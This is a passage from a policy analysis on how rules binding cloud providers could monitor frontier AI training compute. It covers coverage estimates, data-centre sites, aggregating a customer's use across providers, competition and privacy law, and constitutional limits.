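Here r is the share of frontier training that runs on rented chips, and b is the share of that rented capacity held by providers the rule binds.

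Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers do 60% of frontier training on rented chips and that providers bound by the rule hold 90% of the rented capacity. The rule then covers 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or 54%, of frontier training. An official who looked only at the cloud market would see 90% and think the rule reached nearly all frontier training.

The illustration also shows where to look for improvements. Binding the remaining providers would add 6 percentage points. Extending the rule to developers that use their own chips could add as many as 40. In that case the formula needs a second term:

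coverage = r × b + (1 − r) × s

The new variable, s, is the share of self-supplied compute whose owners the rule binds. With s at 100%, coverage in the example rises to 94%, but 40 of those percentage points would depend on self-reporting. An enforcer should publish the two terms separately, because the total alone would be misleading.

### Estimates for the five largest US developers

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), which it gets by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these estimates for December 2025:

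| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

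The medians total about 6.13 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.93 million, or 48%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives median estimates of about 90,000 for Meta's cloud rentals and 60,000 for SpaceXAI's rentals and smaller sites. Including these brings r to about 50%.

The 48% estimate for the rented share is very uncertain. The share would be 30% if OpenAI and Anthropic were both at the bottom of their ranges and the other three were at the top, and 64% if the reverse were true. Both extremes are unlikely because they require all five estimates to be at the ends of their ranges at once. "About half" is a fair summary, but 48% is too precise to quote as a measurement.

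These figures also count all AI use, not just training. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and running models for users. Epoch AI found earlier that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments, not final training runs. Total capacity is therefore a reliable stand-in for training only if renters and self-suppliers divide their chips in similar ways. There is weak evidence that they do. Epoch's very rough estimate of Google DeepMind's R&D compute is about 1 million H100e, compared with about 900,000 at OpenAI.

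The value of b depends on how the legislator defines a provider. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was already using about 250,000 H100e at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which was 8% of all the rented capacity in the estimate. A rule that named only Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have missed this capacity, so b would have been at most 92% and coverage at most 46%. The true figures would have been lower because CoreWeave also rents chips to OpenAI. Abilene is now about four times as large. A list of named companies would lose coverage quickly in this market, and a definition based on how many chips a company operates would keep its coverage longer.

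Both r and b also change when companies sign new deals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceXAI had built for itself, and part of the larger Colossus 2. The deal made SpaceX a cloud provider to a frontier developer without moving any chips. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, so counting it as rented would have added almost 5 percentage points to the rented share at the end of 2025. The rented share could also fall, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An annual calculation would probably be out of date for much of the year.

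### Where the leading developers train

Measuring coverage eventually requires identifying particular buildings, because inspectors need an address. The table lists some of the largest sites. "Dedicated" means another company owns the chips but one developer uses all or nearly all of them. "Rented" means the developer shares the site with other users, and "part-owned" means the developer's parent company shares ownership with outside investors.

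| Developer | Site | Owner | Capacity (H100e) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | Dedicated |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000, shared with Microsoft | Rented |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | Dedicated |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1 | SpaceX | about 280,000 | Dedicated since May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Colossus 2 (part) | SpaceX | unknown | Rented |
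| Google | Pryor (North) | Google | about 310,000 in May 2026 | Self-supplied |
| Google | New Albany | Google | about 210,000 in January 2026 | Self-supplied |
| Google | SpaceX capacity | SpaceX | about 280,000 from October 2026 | Rented |
| Meta | Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | Self-supplied |
| Meta | Hyperion | Meta and outside investors | not yet running | Part-owned |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000, including what it rents out | Self-supplied |
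| Alibaba | Zhangbei | Alibaba | about 130,000 in January 2026 | Self-supplied |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Southeast Asia | various | unknown | Rented |

The capacities come from Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and from its list of sites and users. The list names each site's users but not the work they do there, so the table shows where a developer could train a large model, not where it has definitely done so. The last row relies on the Carnegie Endowment's judgement that the two Chinese companies train models by remote access in the region.

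Five of these sites are the largest known AI data centres in the world: Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta. Together they have about 4.85 million H100e. Abilene and New Carlisle, with 38% of that capacity, clearly belong in the rented share, and Prometheus, with 16%, is self-supply. The remaining 46% is in Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta, which their owners share with customers in unpublished proportions. Outside researchers can only guess at the split, but a regulator could ask the owners for it.

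The Chinese side is much less clear. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only US developers so far. Epoch's list of sites gives no owner or user for DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, which had about 280,000 H100e in April 2026, twice as much as Alibaba's site at Zhangbei. The November 2026 export rule concerns foreign data centres of this kind. A restricted-country company could exceed the rule's threshold of roughly 758 H100s by using 0.3% of the site's capacity.

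Chinese developers that use Chinese chips at home are beyond the reach of any US rule on cloud providers. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at about 100,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. That is small by American standards but well above the roughly 38,000 H100s needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

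Epoch's site data covered about 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. The missing sites are probably smaller on average, but an enforcer can't assume they are unimportant.

### Developers that supply themselves

A rule on "cloud providers" could miss training by Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, for different reasons. Meta doesn't rent out compute, so a duty to identify customers would require nothing of it. Google and SpaceX do have customers, and could comply fully for those customers while training their own models unobserved.

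A regulator that asks Google for its cloud capacity will get a figure that includes a good deal of compute running Google's own models. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but it counts most business use of its Gemini models as cloud. Epoch AI's median estimate is that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half. On that estimate, only about a third of Google's machine-learning compute (0.5 × 0.65) serves outside customers' own workloads or other companies' models.

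Epoch's ranges also indicate how much outsiders can check. For SpaceXAI, the top of the range is 1.3 times the bottom, because SpaceX has disclosed the capacity of its two large sites to investors. For DeepMind, the top is 2.5 times the bottom. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google has from sales figures, but they cannot see how it divides them between DeepMind, advertising and cloud customers. So if a rule requires self-suppliers to report, a regulator could check the total fairly well against chip purchases and electricity use. Checking the allocation within the company would require the power to inspect its internal scheduling records.

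The simplest solution is to apply the duty to anyone who operates a large number of chips, whoever uses them, as BIS's abandoned 2024 reporting proposal would have done. A law that defines the duty in terms of customers would need a separate clause to cover Meta, which operates its own chips.

### Providers that hold equity in their customers

Much of the rented compute sits with companies that have invested in the developer they serve. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three such partnerships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report of January 2025: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. They found that:

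- the cloud companies received equity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue;
- some of them also obtained rights to be consulted, rights of control or forms of exclusivity;
- the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services;
- the partners exchanged sensitive technical and business information.

The staff worried that the partnerships could harm competition by limiting other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers, making it costlier for the developers to switch providers, and giving the cloud companies information that their rivals lack. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

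The last finding is partly good news for a compute-monitoring rule. A provider with close technical ties to its customer may know which model the customer is training and when the training will finish, so it could verify far more than an ordinary cloud contract would allow. But it would also lose money, both as a supplier and as a shareholder, if the training stopped.

Coverage figures should therefore show compute rented from a developer's investors separately. OpenAI and Anthropic contribute 48 percentage points to the rented share. About 19 of those points are Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e, which in 2025 came mainly from Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, supplied another large part of the 48 points. The coverage formula treats all rented compute alike, although only a minority of it at the end of 2025 can have come from providers with no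 stake in the developer.

Shared revenue also makes it hard to attribute compute to a particular developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these sales and books the full revenue. OpenAI did not pay for the chips behind Microsoft's sales and, until 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounts, so it counts this compute in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. It estimates that this choice could change the figures for these developers by 10 to 25%. The effect on estimates of training compute is smaller because these chips run finished models, but a rule that relies on billing records would have the same inconsistency.

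### Sites with several owners and tenants

Different companies may build a data centre, finance it, own its chips and train on them. Outside investors will own part of Meta's Hyperion and already own part of some SpaceXAI data centres, usually through a joint venture or a company set up to hold the asset. Epoch attributes such sites to the technology company, but warns that it does so without strict legal criteria. That is reasonable for research, but a regulator that relied on Epoch's list might address an order to the wrong company.

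Chains of rental also make training runs hard to count. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave as the owner of the Helios data centre and Microsoft as its user. Microsoft rents capacity from specialist AI clouds and passes some of it on to its own customers. If OpenAI trained a model at Helios, CoreWeave would record Microsoft as the customer, and Microsoft would record OpenAI as using chips in a building that Microsoft doesn't run. Both companies might report the same training run, and the regulator would count it twice. Or each might assume that the other has to report it, and neither would.

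It helps to ask what each party can see and do:

| Party | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | The lease and the payments | Very little day to day |
| Landlord or builder | Power and cooling for the whole site | Cut the power to everyone |
| Operator of the chips | Chips in use, hours and utilisation | Suspend a customer |
| Cloud company that resells the capacity | The end customer and its contract | Close the account |
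| Developer | The model, code and data | Stop the run |

The operator of the chips should have to keep the usage records, because no other outsider has accurate data. The reseller should have to identify the end customer and pass the name up the chain, with a shared reference number so that the regulator can match the two reports. Ownership of the building should not matter. A rule that applies to whoever "owns" the compute could bind an investment fund that has never seen any usage data.

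A related problem will arise if Anthropic carries out its reported plan to buy a large number of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic would own the chips but might well place them in another company's data centre. The host wouldn't be renting out processing power, so it might fall outside a definition based on infrastructure as a service, even though its staff could turn off the machines.

### Fewer companies to inspect, fewer sources of information

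Concentration makes supervision easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An inspectorate could probably see most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by visiting six companies: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX.

A developer has few places to take a very large run, because very few companies can offer several hundred thousand chips on one network, and all of them know who the others' big customers are. This advantage for enforcement disappears for smaller runs, since nearly every operating site in Epoch's list is big enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within three months. There is also plenty of capacity outside the five leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that together they probably used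 less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to the same hyperscalers, so the rule reaches that compute only if it binds them.

The drawback is that the regulator depends on a handful of companies for nearly everything it knows. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was probably using the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100 chips at two Amazon campuses, around half of its total compute. If Amazon misconverted chip-hours to FLOP, the regulator's figures for that half would be wrong too, and no other provider's data would reveal the error. With twenty mid-sized providers, one odd set of figures would stand out.

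Custom chips make this worse because the company that operates them is also the main source for how many exist and how fast they are. A regulator can compare a provider's stock of Nvidia chips with Nvidia's sales records, but Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and Google its own TPUs. Epoch relies on Amazon's disclosures for its Trainium figures. A regulator could get better figures by asking the factories that make these chips, but most of those are outside the United States and the EU.

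Market concentration probably helps more than it hurts if the regulator has some independent evidence. Electricity meter readings are a good candidate, since the power company has no stake in how many models Anthropic trains. Without such evidence, having few providers makes the regulator's work easier mainly because it has less to compare.

### Efficient training and the growth of inference

Many people doubt that FLOP thresholds will remain useful. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model may come from a run below the reporting threshold. Developers are also using more of their chips to run finished models, and they improve some models by letting them work longer on each question. A rule about large training runs could therefore miss much of what makes a system powerful.

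The first part of the objection is correct about any fixed level of ability. Suppose, as an illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and that the first developer to reach it uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years another developer could reach it with 10²⁶ FLOP, and in the third year the run would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. In general, an ability that first takes m times the threshold stays above it for log₂(m) halving periods. How long the threshold covers a new ability therefore depends on how far above it the leaders are training.

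But efficiency hasn't made the leaders buy fewer chips. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The amount it used for R&D also grew. Half of its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e, more than twice its entire fleet of 386,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows four to five times a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. In the illustration, a developer that quadruples its training compute every year moves further above a fixed threshold each year, regardless of efficiency gains. A threshold therefore identifies frontier developers quite well but is much worse at stopping others from catching up later.

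Hardware creates a different problem for fixed thresholds. If a single run could use the whole of Colossus 2 at 34% utilisation, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days. If the rule required notice only when a customer reached the threshold, the regulator might not hear about the run until it was nearly over, so the rule would have to require notice when the customer reserves the chips. Regulators also have to raise the threshold periodically to keep ordinary customers out, while more efficient training gives them a reason to lower it. No formula will settle this conflict, so someone has to decide which abilities justify regulation and review the threshold about once a year.

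The growth of inference weakens the threshold more than it weakens enforcement through providers. Serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, and most of them belong to the same providers, which can still report how much capacity a developer has. A regulator could set a second trigger based on capacity, such as the number of H100 equivalents that one customer controls at a time, and then ask the developer what it uses them for. The drawback is that this would catch some companies that only run models, but few customers have 100,000 chips.

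Developers that stay close to the frontier with much less compute are the harder case. Epoch AI cites the leading Chinese developers as companies with fewer resources whose models have globally competitive abilities. They may train below a compute threshold suited to OpenAI, on chips in China or Southeast Asia. Because the coverage formula weights developers by compute, a rule could score 90% while missing all of them. Alongside coverage, an enforcer should therefore publish how many of the developers with the most capable models do at least some of their training with a provider the rule binds.

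## Adding up one customer's use across several providers

Large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually rent compute from several providers at once, and each provider sees only the compute it supplies. If a rule requires each provider to report customers whose use passes a threshold, a developer's total use can be well above the threshold without any provider having to report it.

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s from one provider for 90 days, then 20,000 from another for the next 90. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, each provider supplies about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither amount reaches a threshold of 10²⁶, but together they total 1.24 × 10²⁶. The developer may not have had the rule in mind, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to use several clouds. A rule should therefore routinely add up a customer's use across providers, without treating split use as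 suspicious.

No rule now in force requires providers to send their records to a single body that could add up a customer's total use. The best arrangement is probably for each provider to send a short report to one authority, which calculates the total and checks it against what the customer declares. Sharing the data between providers would be legally riskier and would give competitors information about each other that they shouldn't have.

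### Capacity and total operations

An authority could add up either the capacity a customer has at one moment or the operations it performs over a period. The November 2026 export rule uses capacity, with a threshold of 12 million TPP. California and New York use total operations, with a threshold of 10²⁶. Here is the arithmetic for H100 chips that run at 40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

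- One H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so 12 million TPP is about 750 chips.
- In 90 days (7.8 million seconds), 750 chips perform 750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips. The earlier figure of 38,000 assumed 34% utilisation.

A customer with 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The figures in the next table come from the same arithmetic, applied to hypothetical customers.

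| Customer | Chips | Period | Aggregate TPP | Total operations | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short experiment | 800 | 1 week | 12.6 million | 1.9 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Long project | 700 | 1 year | 11.1 million | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Four providers, 500 chips at each | 2,000 | 90 days | 31.6 million | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | Only in total | No |
| Frontier training run | 40,000 | 90 days | 632 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
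| Running a finished model | 10,000 | 3 years | 158 million | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The short experiment exceeds the capacity threshold, while the long project stays below it despite doing more computation. A much higher capacity threshold, such as 100,000 chips, would miss the frontier training run, which a threshold of 10²⁶ operations catches.

The last customer has trained nothing. It passes 10²⁶ because its total keeps growing for as long as it rents chips, so a threshold on total operations needs a time limit. If the authority counted only the past 90 days, this customer would fall below the threshold, at 3.1 × 10²⁵, but so would the developer in the opening example, whose work took 180 days. A one-year window would catch that developer but also this customer, at about 1.3 × 10²⁶. A long window with a follow-up question to the customer seems better than a short one, because asking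 takes little effort and missing a training run could matter a great deal.

A regulator can add up a customer's operations across providers whenever they happened, but can add up capacities only if the customer had them at the same time. The developer in the opening example never had more than 20,000 chips at once, so a capacity threshold of 30,000 would miss it even with perfect records from both providers. But a provider knows the capacity on the day the customer signs the contract, whereas the total number of operations takes time to build up. A regulator that wants early warning should use capacity, and one that has to establish afterwards whether a developer crossed a legal threshold needs the total.

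### What "linked data centers" adds up

The export rule partly solves the counting problem by adding together capacity at "linked data centers", connected sites that Holland & Knight describes as a single pooled resource.

The test therefore depends on how the sites work together, not on who owns them. Two sites of one operator might still count separately if they cannot pass work to each other, and two companies might have to count their sites as one if they pooled them for a customer. A private connection between two companies' clouds is an ordinary product and probably does not create a pool by itself. The answer is less clear if the customer's own software spreads work over both clouds, because the customer would then have a pool that neither operator built or necessarily knows about.

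The rule counts chips at unconnected operators separately, so the customer with 500 chips at each of four providers is below the threshold at all of them. BIS had little choice, because the rule depends on what a seller of chips knows. A seller can ask a data centre about its customers, but the data centre has no way to tell the seller what those customers use at competing providers.

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that even a single operator may find it hard to tell how much capacity a customer had at a given site, because customers may share machines and work may move between connected sites. A rule meant to catch large training runs could avoid much of this difficulty by adding up capacity per customer instead of per site. It would count everything that a company and its affiliates rent from any provider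 the rule binds, wherever the chips are.

### Training one model at distant sites

Splitting use across providers would matter much less for a rule about large training runs if a developer could not train one model on chips in different places. Until recently there were good reasons to think a developer couldn't. In the usual method, each site has a copy of the model and processes different data, and all the sites exchange their updates after every step. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. Each site must then send two terabytes per step, which takes 16 seconds over a very fast link of one terabit per second. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle most of the time.

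Researchers have greatly reduced this delay by letting each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight groups of chips trained a model this way as well as they did with constant exchange, while communicating 500 times less. In the illustration, that would cut the 16 seconds to about 0.03 seconds per step. Their models were tiny by frontier standards, though, with at most 400 million weights.

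A year later, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines from 30 independent providers on three continents. According to its technical report, the chips spent 83 to 96% of their time computing. A compute-monitoring rule could miss a run like this because each provider handled only a small part of it. But the run was also small, at about 6 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/1,700 of 10²⁶. That figure assumes a trillion units of text and the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each unit.

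Large companies can split much larger training runs across sites on their own networks. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. Epoch AI argued in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over some two dozen sites without a large increase in time or cost. That assumes fast dedicated links, which are easier for one owner to arrange than for a group of competing providers. There seems to be no public example of a run near 10²⁶ operations split across unrelated providers' chips.

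Distance between sites is thus a weak barrier to splitting a training run, and it is probably getting weaker. Reinforcement learning weakens it further, because chips that only generate attempts at a task can be almost anywhere and send back the results. Chip orders are a better way to catch a split run, because splitting does not reduce the total work. If five providers supplied equal parts of a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, each would have an order for about 6,400 H100s. If every provider reported orders of that size to an authority, it could find the run without knowing how the sites communicate.

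### Four ways to count

| Method | Data needed | Who sees the data | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a central authority | Customer's identity, type and number of chips, dates, from every provider | The authority | Misses providers outside the rule and chips the customer owns; one leak exposes everybody |
| Sharing between providers | The same | The customer's other suppliers, who compete with each other | Competition law; any provider that stays out leaves a gap |
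| Declarations by customers | The customer's total across all providers and its own chips | The authority | The customer may leave something out |
| Records of chip suppliers | Chips sold, by type, buyer and destination | The suppliers and the authority | Identify the owner of the chips but not the user; miss chips a company designs for itself |

A central authority is the obvious body to add up a customer's use across providers, but it should ask them for chips and hours rather than totals in FLOP. If one provider assumes 30% utilisation and another 50%, their combined total means very little. The authority can apply the same utilisation assumption to every provider and use one conversion table for Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It also needs start and end dates to work out which periods of use overlapped.

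Matching a customer's accounts across providers will probably be harder than adding up the usage. A developer may sign with one provider through its main company and with another through a subsidiary. The Legal Entity Identifier, used in finance, partly solves this problem. It is a 20-character code that links a company to its entry in a worldwide register, which often names its parent. Regulators in the United States and the EU require the code in reports on derivatives trades. A compute register could also require it, alongside the shared reference number needed for resellers.

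The authority doesn't need a report on every customer. Say that each of k providers reports only customers whose use exceeds a floor f. The most the authority can miss for any one customer is then:

largest possible gap = k × f

With ten providers and a floor of 10²⁵ operations, the gap could be 10²⁶, so the authority might miss an entire run that it is looking for. With a floor of 10²⁴, it would miss at most a tenth of that. Performing 10²⁴ operations in 90 days takes about 320 H100s, which would cost around $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. That floor is much lower than the GPT-4 level at which Egan and Heim proposed to start, and it would cover many companies that will never train a frontier model. These companies should not have to undergo the full identity checks. A one-line report would be enough until the combined total came close to the threshold.

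Sharing between providers is less attractive, even apart from the legal problems. Google, which trains competing models, would learn how much compute OpenAI has reserved elsewhere. A partial remedy is secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a sum without seeing each other's figures. Employers in Boston have used it to measure pay gaps without showing one another their payrolls. But if a customer has only two providers, each can find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total, so the calculation would have to give only a yes-or-no answer. Somebody would also have to decide which customers to run it for.

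Only the customer knows all of its use, including use of its own chips, and which chips worked on which model. Its declaration is therefore the most complete source, but also the easiest to falsify. False declarations are easier to detect if the customer has to list each provider separately, because the authority can then compare each line with that provider's report. If a customer left out a provider bound by the rule, the omission would go unnoticed only if that provider also failed to report the customer. Leaving out a foreign provider that the rule does not bind would be harder to detect, so the authority has to rely on the penalty for a false declaration to deter it.

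The authority can use supplier records to check whether the other figures are plausible. For example, the monthly reports that some chip sellers must send to BIS give the parties, product classifications, quantities and processing performance, according to Legal 500. If such records show that an operator has bought 10,000 chips, it cannot have rented out more than 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it reports 4 million, the authority could ask about the other 3.2 million. The authority would also notice operators that own many chips but have never filed a report.

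### Data exchange and joint refusal under competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. An exchange of information can itself be such an agreement, or evidence of one. A provider that saw a list of who rents how many chips, and until when, would learn how much spare capacity its rivals have and which of their customers will soon be looking for a new contract. Providers could use this information to compete harder, or to keep prices up and leave one another's customers alone. Competition authorities worry more about such coordination when there are few companies.

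The American cement industry provides a close precedent. Cement makers used to guarantee builders a price for all the cement that a particular job needed. Some builders ordered the full amount from each of several makers and took the extra if the market price rose. The makers pooled their contract records to catch this, and the Supreme Court held in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) that companies may share information to protect themselves from fraud. Cloud providers could argue that they too are only checking whether one customer's orders add up to too much. But their motive would be different, because the builders were cheating the cement makers, while a developer that rents from three clouds is not cheating any of them.

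The EU's Court of Justice accepted such a register in principle in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about Spanish lenders that shared data on borrowers' debts. Its conditions were that the market was not highly concentrated, that lenders could not identify each other from the data, and that all lenders could use the register on equal terms. A cloud register would have difficulty meeting the first condition in a market as concentrated as the UK's.

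Providers would take a greater legal risk if they agreed to stop serving a customer. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court found the boycott unlawful and said it would be unlawful even if the copying was illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. Cloud companies that jointly cut off a developer could not rely on a good safety reason as a defense.

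The legal risk is much smaller if the providers never deal with each other. Each one reports to the authority, which adds up the figures and sends every provider a separate order. Providers that obey a legal order have not made an agreement with each other, and each can still refuse a customer on its own initiative. An order should contain little beyond the instruction itself. If an order to suspend a customer also listed the customer's other suppliers, it would pass on information that the providers may not exchange.

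### Reports to the government

Central reporting avoids most of the competition problem, but US privacy law restricts it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, a description that fits cloud providers well. It forbids them to give the government the contents of a customer's files, or records about the customer, unless an exception applies, such as consent, an emergency or a court order.

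Another exception in privacy law lets providers disclose records, but not contents, to anyone other than the government. Amazon could therefore tell Google how many chips a customer rents without violating privacy law, though competition law may forbid it. Sending the same figure to the Commerce Department would carry little risk under competition law, but privacy law restricts it.

A government agency with the right legal authority can subpoena a customer's name, address, length and type of service, and means of payment, but it usually needs a court order for more detailed records. Subpoenas and court orders work when an investigator already suspects someone, but not for regular reports meant to identify large customers. An agency cannot remove the obstacle by regulation, because a regulation does not override a statute. A legislature that creates a reporting duty should add an exception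 to the 1986 Act at the same time. Until then, a provider could ask large customers to consent to the reports in their contracts.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would remove part of the obstacle by amending the exceptions for both contents and records. It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers with links to US adversaries, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

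Gottheimer's co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, said in the press release that the bill would require cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the release's own description of the bill mentions only voluntary reports. He may have been thinking of Gottheimer's earlier draft from January, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). That draft would have required US providers to verify their foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies when one had links to a listed foreign entity.

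Neither text would solve the counting problem. Both concern foreign customers, so the largest American developers would not appear in the reports. The January draft covers the customer's identity but not how much compute it uses. Voluntary reports can also leave the total incomplete. If only three of a customer's five providers choose to report, the authority has a lower limit for the customer's use but doesn't know how far above it the true figure is.

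### How banks do it

Financial regulators have faced the same problem for decades, because a person can hold accounts at several banks. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set up two channels for sharing information.

Under section 314(a), the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sends the names of suspects to thousands of financial institutions. Each must search its recent accounts and transactions and report any match, normally within two weeks. The institutions reply only to FinCEN and may not tell the customer. A compute authority could use a similar procedure to find every provider used by a developer it already has questions about. This would be the least intrusive option because it would need no permanent register, but it would not reveal a large developer that the authority had not thought to ask about.

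Section 314(b) lets financial institutions share information with each other if they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. Taking part is voluntary. An institution must notify FinCEN first, check that the other institution has done the same, and keep the information secure. In return, Section 314(b) protects it from liability under federal law, state law and its own contracts. Cloud providers have no equivalent, and any plan for them to share customer data would need one. But the model fits badly because it depends on suspicion, and a developer that rents 10,000 chips from each of four providers has given none of them reason to suspect it.

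The older system of cash reports is closer to what a compute threshold needs. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN, which can combine reports from different banks. Customers share responsibility for an accurate count, since breaking up transactions to avoid a report is a crime. The drawback is that banks file around 20 million reports a year. A compute register would have far fewer entries, even if reporting started at a few hundred chips.

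Title I of the U.S. Congress' *Cybersecurity Act Of 2015* (2015), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, so some people might look to it for the protection that cloud companies lack. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. In December 2026 the exemption is in force only if Congress has renewed it again, so a company should check before relying on it.

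The answer hardly matters for compute monitoring, because the exemption covers only technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against one, and a customer's rental of 20,000 chips is neither. The Act also states that it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, the two things providers would need permission for.

### The constitutional objections

A register of who uses how much compute would raise civil-liberties questions even if Congress removed the statutory obstacles to it. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) examines how customers and providers might challenge such a register under the US Constitution. Her answer depends almost entirely on what information the provider must hand over.

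The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A search by a private company does not normally count, but it can if the company is acting for the government. Courts have mostly considered this in cases about online platforms that look for images of child abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because the law required it to report such images when it found them but not to look for them. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal for IaaS providers would have been safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge on this reasoning, since it covered only training runs the provider knew about. A rule that made providers inspect customers' training data would be much more vulnerable to such a challenge.

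Customers must also show that they could reasonably expect privacy. Lu argues that they can for encrypted data, especially if they use confidential computing to keep even the provider from reading it. She compares encryption to a locked container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and compares it to writing in a foreign language, arguing that the Fourth Amendment does not protect people from someone who works out the meaning. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has taken the scale and sensitivity of digital data seriously in more recent decisions on mobile phones. Her argument is plausible, but no court has settled the question for data in the cloud.

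Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), and Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer bought, its usage logs and similar records the same way. The provider needs these records for billing, and they don't reveal the contents of anything.

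The provider could raise a First Amendment objection that the government is forcing it to speak. Courts readily accept duties to disclose commercial information that is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A report that a company rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days clearly qualifies, but a report that the company's model could help with cyberattacks probably doesn't, because the provider would have to give an opinion about something it cannot see. The 2024 proposal included a similar requirement, covering models whose capabilities could aid malicious cyber activity.

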